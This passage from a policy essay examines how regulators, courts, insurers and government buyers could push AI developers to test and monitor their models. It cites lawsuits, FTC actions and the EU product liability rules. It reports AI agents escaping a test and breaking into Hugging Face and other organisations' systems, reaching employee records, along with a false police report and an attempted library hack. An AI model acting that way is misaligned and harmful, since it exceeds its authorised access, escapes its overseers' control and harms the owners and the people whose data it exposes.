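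The older law is therefore broader than SB 53, and breaking it could cost far more. But SB 53 clearly requires a developer to follow its own framework, while nobody can say exactly which test practices a judge will find unfair under the older law. A developer that can't tell what the law forbids may spend money on lawyers instead of monitoring. New York's and Illinois's larger penalties for repeat violations don't solve this problem, since $3 million is still too little to change a large developer's decision.

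Other states are also using their general laws. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm from ChatGPT, alleging deceptive practices and public nuisance, and wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Personal liability would address a weakness of company fines, because a manager who left before the company paid would still have something to lose. Private groups have also sued OpenAI and four rivals under California's Unfair Competition Law, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

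### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices anywhere in the United States. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, and how they limit harm to children and teenagers. The FTC can issue such orders for a study without suspecting any company of breaking the law. In an earlier demand to OpenAI, which leaked to the press in July 2023, the FTC asked about the security of users' data and about false statements that ChatGPT had made about real people.

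Both inquiries bear on reliability, since a chatbot that encourages a teenager's self-harm is not doing what its developer intends, but neither was about agents that escape from tests. The studies are also slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its findings until September 2024. A frontier developer would have replaced its models many times in that period.

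If the FTC finds deception, it usually can't fine the company for a first offence. It can obtain an order, then seek large penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for breaking it, about 9% of its revenue in the previous year. With an AI developer, the FTC would first compare the company's public promises about monitoring with what it did. The September 2026 accord at the White House gives the FTC more promises to check.

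Whether the FTC will check them depends on the administration in office. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the agency's two Democratic commissioners. That December, citing the administration's AI policy, the FTC cancelled a year-old order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Rytr had agreed to the order. Developers will notice that an administration can withdraw an FTC order when they decide how seriously to take one.

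### What holds authorities back

A state attorney general is an elected official with a separate mandate, so California could sue when Washington did not. The European Commission faces pressure from the US government, which objected strongly to the fine on X and later that month barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the US. All but a few of the companies that the AI Office supervises most closely are American. Officials who restricted the sale of an American model would have to expect a trade dispute as well as a lawsuit.

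Governments also fear that strict enforcement will drive developers away. A threat to leave Europe isn't very credible from a company that earns 20% of its revenue there, because it would give up that revenue every year to avoid a single fine of 3%. Developers can more plausibly threaten to release new models in Europe later than elsewhere. Meta did something like this in 2024, when it withheld from the EU a new model that could process images and blamed unpredictable regulation. When developers do this, European businesses lose access to the best tools and complain to their governments.

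A developer that leaves a market can still harm the people in it, however. An agent that escapes from a test in California can reach a server in Paris even if its developer sells nothing in France. That weakens the argument for lenient enforcement, but it also shows the limits of one government's power. The Commission could fine a developer with no customers, staff or property in Europe, but it might be unable to collect the money.

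Regulators have more trouble getting information about AI than about most industries. A factory inspector can take a water sample from the river, but the evidence about an AI agent is in the developer's logs, and officials may need the developer's help to understand them. California alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation by refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". Now that the state has sued, it can demand internal records and question executives under oath through the court. OpenAI can contest those demands too, but a judge will rule on them.

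Courts are slow even when they agree with the authority. The lead-paint case began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. Courts can also undo years of work. The European Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and a court annulled the fine in 2022 because of faults in the Commission's economic analysis. An AI Office with few specialists has reason to fear that its decisions will be annulled too, particularly if it has to prove that a test was not "state of the art".

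Companies can also challenge the law itself in court. xAI has sued over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that xAI argues the law violates the constitutional right to free speech by compelling it to speak, destroys the value of trade secrets, and is too vague. If a court accepted the strictest version of the free speech argument, nearly any law requiring disclosure could be at risk. SB 53 would be an obvious target because it consists largely of duties to publish and report.

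AB 2013 has no enforcement clause, so the state would probably have to rely on the Unfair Competition Law, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The act also doesn't specify how detailed the training data summary must be. Even if xAI lost its case, it could publish a very short summary and wait to see whether anyone objected.

### Starting gently and becoming stricter

An authority that can't pursue every breach has to decide how to treat a developer it catches for the first time. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that it should normally begin with persuasion. If the company doesn't improve, the authority warns it, then fines it, and eventually revokes its right to operate. Most cases should end at the first or second step, because the company knows that the later steps are harsher.

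Starting with persuasion suits frontier AI in some ways. There are few developers, so officials deal with the same ones repeatedly and can remember who kept their word. The rules are new, so a company may break one because it misunderstood it. Persuasion also takes less staff than litigation, which leaves more people to deal with companies that refuse to change. A company that expects help after a first mistake also has more reason to report it.

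Good evidence for escalation comes from American air-pollution law, under which regulators inspect repeat offenders more often and fine them more heavily. The economists Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer estimated in 2020 that replacing this system with constant fines would increase the damage from pollution by 164%. The result concerns industrial plants, whose emissions regulators can measure. It shows the value of treating repeat offenders more severely, but it doesn't show that the first response should carry no penalty.

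If the first penalty is only a warning, Alpha does best by skipping its tests until it is caught. Suppose Alpha saves $8 million each time it skips the tests, the authority has a 10% chance of catching it at each release, and after the warning the authority watches so closely that Alpha always runs them. Alpha will then release ten untested models on average. Each untested model added $60 million of expected harm in the original example, so giving a warning first leads to about $600 million of expected harm. A $600 million fine the first time Alpha was caught would have made it run the tests from the start, even with the same 10% chance of detection.

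The authority can reduce this loss without giving up on persuasion. After it catches Alpha once, it can check the logs and penalize Alpha for every earlier release without tests. It can publish its warnings, which drives away some of Alpha's customers. It can reserve leniency for developers that report and fix their own mistakes.

Critics of starting with warnings have a more serious objection when the first failure could be catastrophic. A series of warnings makes sense for a factory that slightly exceeds its smoke limit, because nothing irreversible happens between inspections. But if a model that can attack power grids is missing a safeguard, officials can't wait to see whether the company offends again. They should therefore base their first response on the danger as well as the company's record. An incomplete document might call for a conversation, while running a hacking test without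 monitors might call for an immediate order to stop.

Long cooperation can also make officials too sympathetic to the companies they supervise, especially if they depend on those companies for technical explanations and hope to work for them later. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2010 that American companies that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law were more likely to follow through when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. Persuasion seems to need the support of regular inspections, but companies that feel threatened may make promises they don't keep.

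The EU has escalated one step at a time, from a year of dialogue to formal demands and perhaps soon to formal proceedings. California went from a subpoena to a lawsuit in under seven weeks, after concluding that OpenAI was withholding information. The Commission's approach gives developers a better chance to correct honest mistakes, but its later steps are untested. It has not yet fined a developer of a general-purpose model under the AI Act or taken such a model off the market. Developers therefore have to guess how far it would go, and those under the most competitive pressure have a reason to assume it would not go far.

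## Liability, insurance and public purchasing

Liability law lets people harmed by an AI system make the developer compensate them, whereas fines go to the state. It also leaves the developer to decide how to avoid further claims. Insurers and governments can likewise reward reliability without prescribing how to achieve it. Insurers can charge lower premiums to developers that take care, and governments can refuse to buy from those that don't.

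### Negligence and strict liability

A developer pays for harm under a negligence rule only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay no matter how careful it was.

If victims could always recover their full losses, Alpha would run the tests in the worked example under either rule. The tests cost $20 million and reduce the expected harm from $100 million to $40 million. Under strict liability, Alpha expects to pay $100 million if it skips the tests and $60 million if it runs them, including their cost. Under negligence, if judges consider the tests part of reasonable care, it expects to pay $100 million if it skips them and only $20 million if it runs them, because it owes nothing for an accident that happens despite the tests.

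The remaining $40 million affects whether Alpha releases the model. If the model would earn $50 million before these costs, Alpha would release it under negligence but not under strict liability. Withholding the model is the right result if it is worth little more to its users than they pay for it, but if it is worth far more, strict liability could keep a useful product off the market.

In a negligence case, a court must also decide what a careful developer would have done. OpenAI could point out that other major developers work similarly, but that may not be enough. In 1932 an American appeal court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs at the time had none. Courts can define reasonable care without a published standard, but they do so one case at a time, after someone has been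 hurt. A published standard would shorten the arguments over what counts as reasonable care. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) suggests that good practices could become a benchmark for "reasonable care" even before a law requires them.

### When victims can't make a developer pay

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better than regulation when companies understand their risks better than officials do, since an official who knows less may require the wrong precaution. Liability is also cheaper to run, because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or when it would probably escape a lawsuit. Frontier AI needs both, because developers know the most about their models but could do more damage than they can pay for.

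A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a start-up with $300 million in assets trains the model in the worked example under strict liability. A $2 billion accident would cost it only $300 million, so reducing the chance of an accident by three percentage points is worth $9 million to it. That is less than the tests cost, so it skips them. It would need assets of about $670 million for the tests to be worth their cost. The largest developers could afford $2 billion, but not the cost of a pandemic or a long failure of a national power grid.

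Victims also have to prove what caused the harm. If criminals use Alpha's model to hack a hospital, the hospital has to show that the model's help made a difference, and the record of that help is probably on Alpha's computers.

Some losses are large in total but too small for any one person to sue over. A $2 billion loss spread evenly over ten million people is $200 each, less than many lawyers charge for an hour. Class actions can make such claims worth bringing, because a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. But many customer contracts forbid class actions, and American courts often refuse to compensate financial losses when there is no injury, property damage or broken contract.

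The harm from OpenAI's agents is spread out in this way. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. California's public lawsuit alleges that some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. An employee would struggle to show how much this had harmed them.

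### The private suits over the Hugging Face attack

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed the first private suit over the attack in September 2026. It wants a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST is not seeking compensation, and the suit is not a class action. Hugging Face is not a party. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

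LASST has to show that the attack harmed LASST itself. It says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack, but a judge may consider this a cost it chose to take on. It also has to show that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, which applies to people who "knowingly" enter a computer system without permission.

OpenAI can't defend itself by arguing that its agents acted on their own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes a California law, in force since January 2026, that rules out this defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. But the law doesn't make developers strictly liable, and losing this defence doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in. The best evidence for LASST, the nonprofit suing OpenAI, may be the alert of 27 June, which staff traced to the agents before letting the test continue.

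The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups sued five developers in November, also seeking only an injunction. Their complaint lists incidents such as a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university's digital library. Either suit could force companies to change how they test, but not to pay for the harm their agents did. Hugging Face would have a more direct claim, since it paid for its own investigation and the anti-hacking law lets the owner of a computer recover such costs.

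### The EU's Product Liability Directive

EU law has held manufacturers strictly liable for defective products since 1985, and legislators updated the rules in 2024, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains. Member states must write the new directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date. It expressly includes software, and therefore AI systems.

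A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A company can also be liable for a defect that a later update introduces, or for failing to supply a security update the product needs. This gives it a reason to keep the product reliable after the sale.

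The directive makes these claims easier to prove. Judges can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems could serve as such rules, so postponing them has also delayed victims' ability to rely on them to establish a defect.

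Compensation under the directive is mainly for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses, and notes that JPMorgan leaves such losses with the client. If an agent sends a customer's savings to the wrong account, the customer has to rely on the contract or some other law. Hugging Face could not have used the directive because it protects only individuals, and because OpenAI had never put its research model on the market.

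The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over AI when somebody was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament's centrist groups disagree about whether to revive the rules. A Green member responded to the argument about innovation by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the parliament, discuss the gaps left by the withdrawal.

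### What an insurer can pass on

An insurer that must pay claims against a developer has a reason to find out how likely they are. It can charge less if the developer tests its systems well, require precautions such as monitoring, or exclude certain losses from the policy.

Suppose Alpha could insure everything it stands to lose in the worked example. The tests cut its own expected loss by $12 million, so an insurer that can verify them would lower the premium by about that much. Alpha would have saved the same amount without insurance, and the saving is still less than the tests cost. The premium reflects only the losses that fall on the developer, so the discount would be $60 million if Alpha owed its victims the full $2 billion. But if the insurer can't tell whether Alpha ran the tests, it has to charge the same premium either way, and Alpha has less reason to run them than it had without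 insurance.

Insurance can improve on liability alone. An optimistic manager may ignore a 5% chance of disaster, but has to pay a premium this year. Governments can also make insurance compulsory. A start-up with only $300 million in assets could not pay a $2 billion claim itself, but an insurer that might have to pay it would charge the start-up for the whole risk.

Cyber insurers already make precautions a condition of cover. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a policy because the customer had wrongly stated that it protected its servers with a second login check. The customer agreed to give up the policy. An insurer could likewise seek to cancel an AI developer's policy if the developer switched off its monitors.

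### Whether insurers cover AI losses

Most insurance policies don't mention AI losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) found that most of the risk from AI agents is covered by ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies that don't price it. An insurer that has not priced a risk gives its customers no reason to reduce it. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI losses. Since January 2026, for example, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion leaves the whole loss with the customer, which may make the customer more careful or may just leave the people it harms without compensation.

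Insurers may also be too optimistic. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey they cite, only one business in five reported having mature controls on autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is at most weak evidence that insurers are too optimistic.

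Insurers have two technical problems with AI agents. The first is that they usually set prices from past losses, but the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so loss records go out of date quickly. The second problem is that more than 80% of deployments depend on three developers' models, and a defect in one could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had a similar effect in July 2024. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that it cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of this.

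Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to set prices partly from performance tests and simulated attacks. They still consider shared incident data and auditable standards essential, so insurance depends on both more than liability does. They recommend compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database like the one NASA runs for aviation. They think that with these measures in place, companies could buy cover worth billions of dollars by 2030. The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents, and several co-authors work for other insurers, so they have an interest in that forecast. But they warn that agents are becoming harder to insure, because their abilities are improving faster than their reliability.

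One of their recommendations is that insurers, for now, exclude losses caused by failures at the company supplying the model. This would protect insurers from a large number of claims, but it would also weaken the pressure on developers, because an insurer that doesn't pay for a developer's mistakes has little reason to ask which developer a bank uses. Developers would need their own insurance policies.

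Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier developers might insure the largest risks by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then pay part of the cost of the others' accidents, so it would want proof that they ran their tests, and the mutual could demand it. They also propose government support for losses too large for any private insurer.

Fear of lawsuits can keep insurers from learning what went wrong. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found in 2023 that lawyers handling the response to cyberattacks often told investigators not to write a report, or to leave out their recommendations, in case an opponent obtained the document and used it in court. An AI developer would have the same reason not to record its findings, and other companies would then repeat its mistakes. Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require a structured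 technical report before settling a major claim, and governments to clarify liability and make voluntary reporting easier. Courts could also keep such reports out of claims for damages, as American courts do with air-crash investigators' conclusions. Victims would still need access to the underlying logs as evidence.

### Buying from developers that test

Suppose a tax agency wants an AI assistant to answer questions from the public. It could require every bidder to score at least 98% on questions the agency keeps secret, and to monitor all its tests of hacking ability. It could also have an outside team repeat the tests twice a year, and hold back a tenth of the price until the assistant passes.

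If the contract would earn Alpha $50 million, and running the $20 million tests raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points, the tests add $10 million to its expected earnings. That covers the $8 million shortfall in the worked example. The agency should require every bidder to run the tests, because if they only earn extra marks, Beta can skip them and win on price.

Purchasing requirements need a test that measures the right thing and a pass mark the agency can defend, but agencies can introduce them without incident data. American agencies already buy cloud computing in a similar way. A programme called FedRAMP assesses a service's security once so that many agencies can rely on the result. A single agency would struggle to write good AI tests, so Trout and colleagues suggest that governments refer to effective private standards when they buy.

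A government can use its purchasing to influence developers without passing a law on AI, but its influence depends on how much they want its business. It may also use that influence to ask for fewer restrictions on how models are used. Arbel cites the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, which was about limits Anthropic had placed on military uses of its models, as evidence of how much federal purchasing matters to even a leading developer.

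### Paying for safety work

Arbel proposes rewards partly because binding federal rules face strong opposition in the United States. He would give developers a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the American credit for drugs that treat rare diseases. The credit is meant to change how rich companies spend their money. Arbel notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but later gave the team only 1% to 2%.

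He also suggests a credit for customers, perhaps 10% of what they spend on AI services that pass a safety certification. This could influence foreign developers too, because an uncertified Chinese model would become relatively more expensive for American businesses. He proposes rewarding developers that lead on safety with priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data.

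A tax credit for safety work requires officials to decide what qualifies. Arbel acknowledges that this is difficult, since many safety scores rise simply because a model becomes more capable. He proposes audits, and argues that companies already have so much reason to invest in capabilities that it would be irrational to divert a modest safety subsidy to that work. But a company can claim the credit without diverting anything, by relabeling work it was already doing.

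Even when every claim is honest, a government can waste money by paying developers that would have run the tests anyway. Suppose it pays $9 million each to ten developers, six of which would have tested without the payment. It spends $90 million on four extra test programmes, or $22.5 million each. That is more than the tests cost, but well below the $60 million of expected harm that each programme prevents. If nine of the ten would have tested anyway, the government pays $90 million for one extra programme, which is more than the expected harm it prevents.

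The energy-efficiency credits that Arbel takes as a model for his customer credit had this problem. The economists Sébastien Houde and Joseph Aldy studied American rebates for efficient appliances and estimated that about 70% of the people who claimed one would have bought such an appliance anyway. Arbel also cites a US workplace-safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. But workplaces generally need a good safety record to join, so the figure is weak evidence that membership made them safer.

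A government can reduce the waste by paying only for spending above a company's past level, as the main American research tax credit does. Alpha would then get nothing for tests it already runs, while a rival that had neglected testing for years could collect the most.
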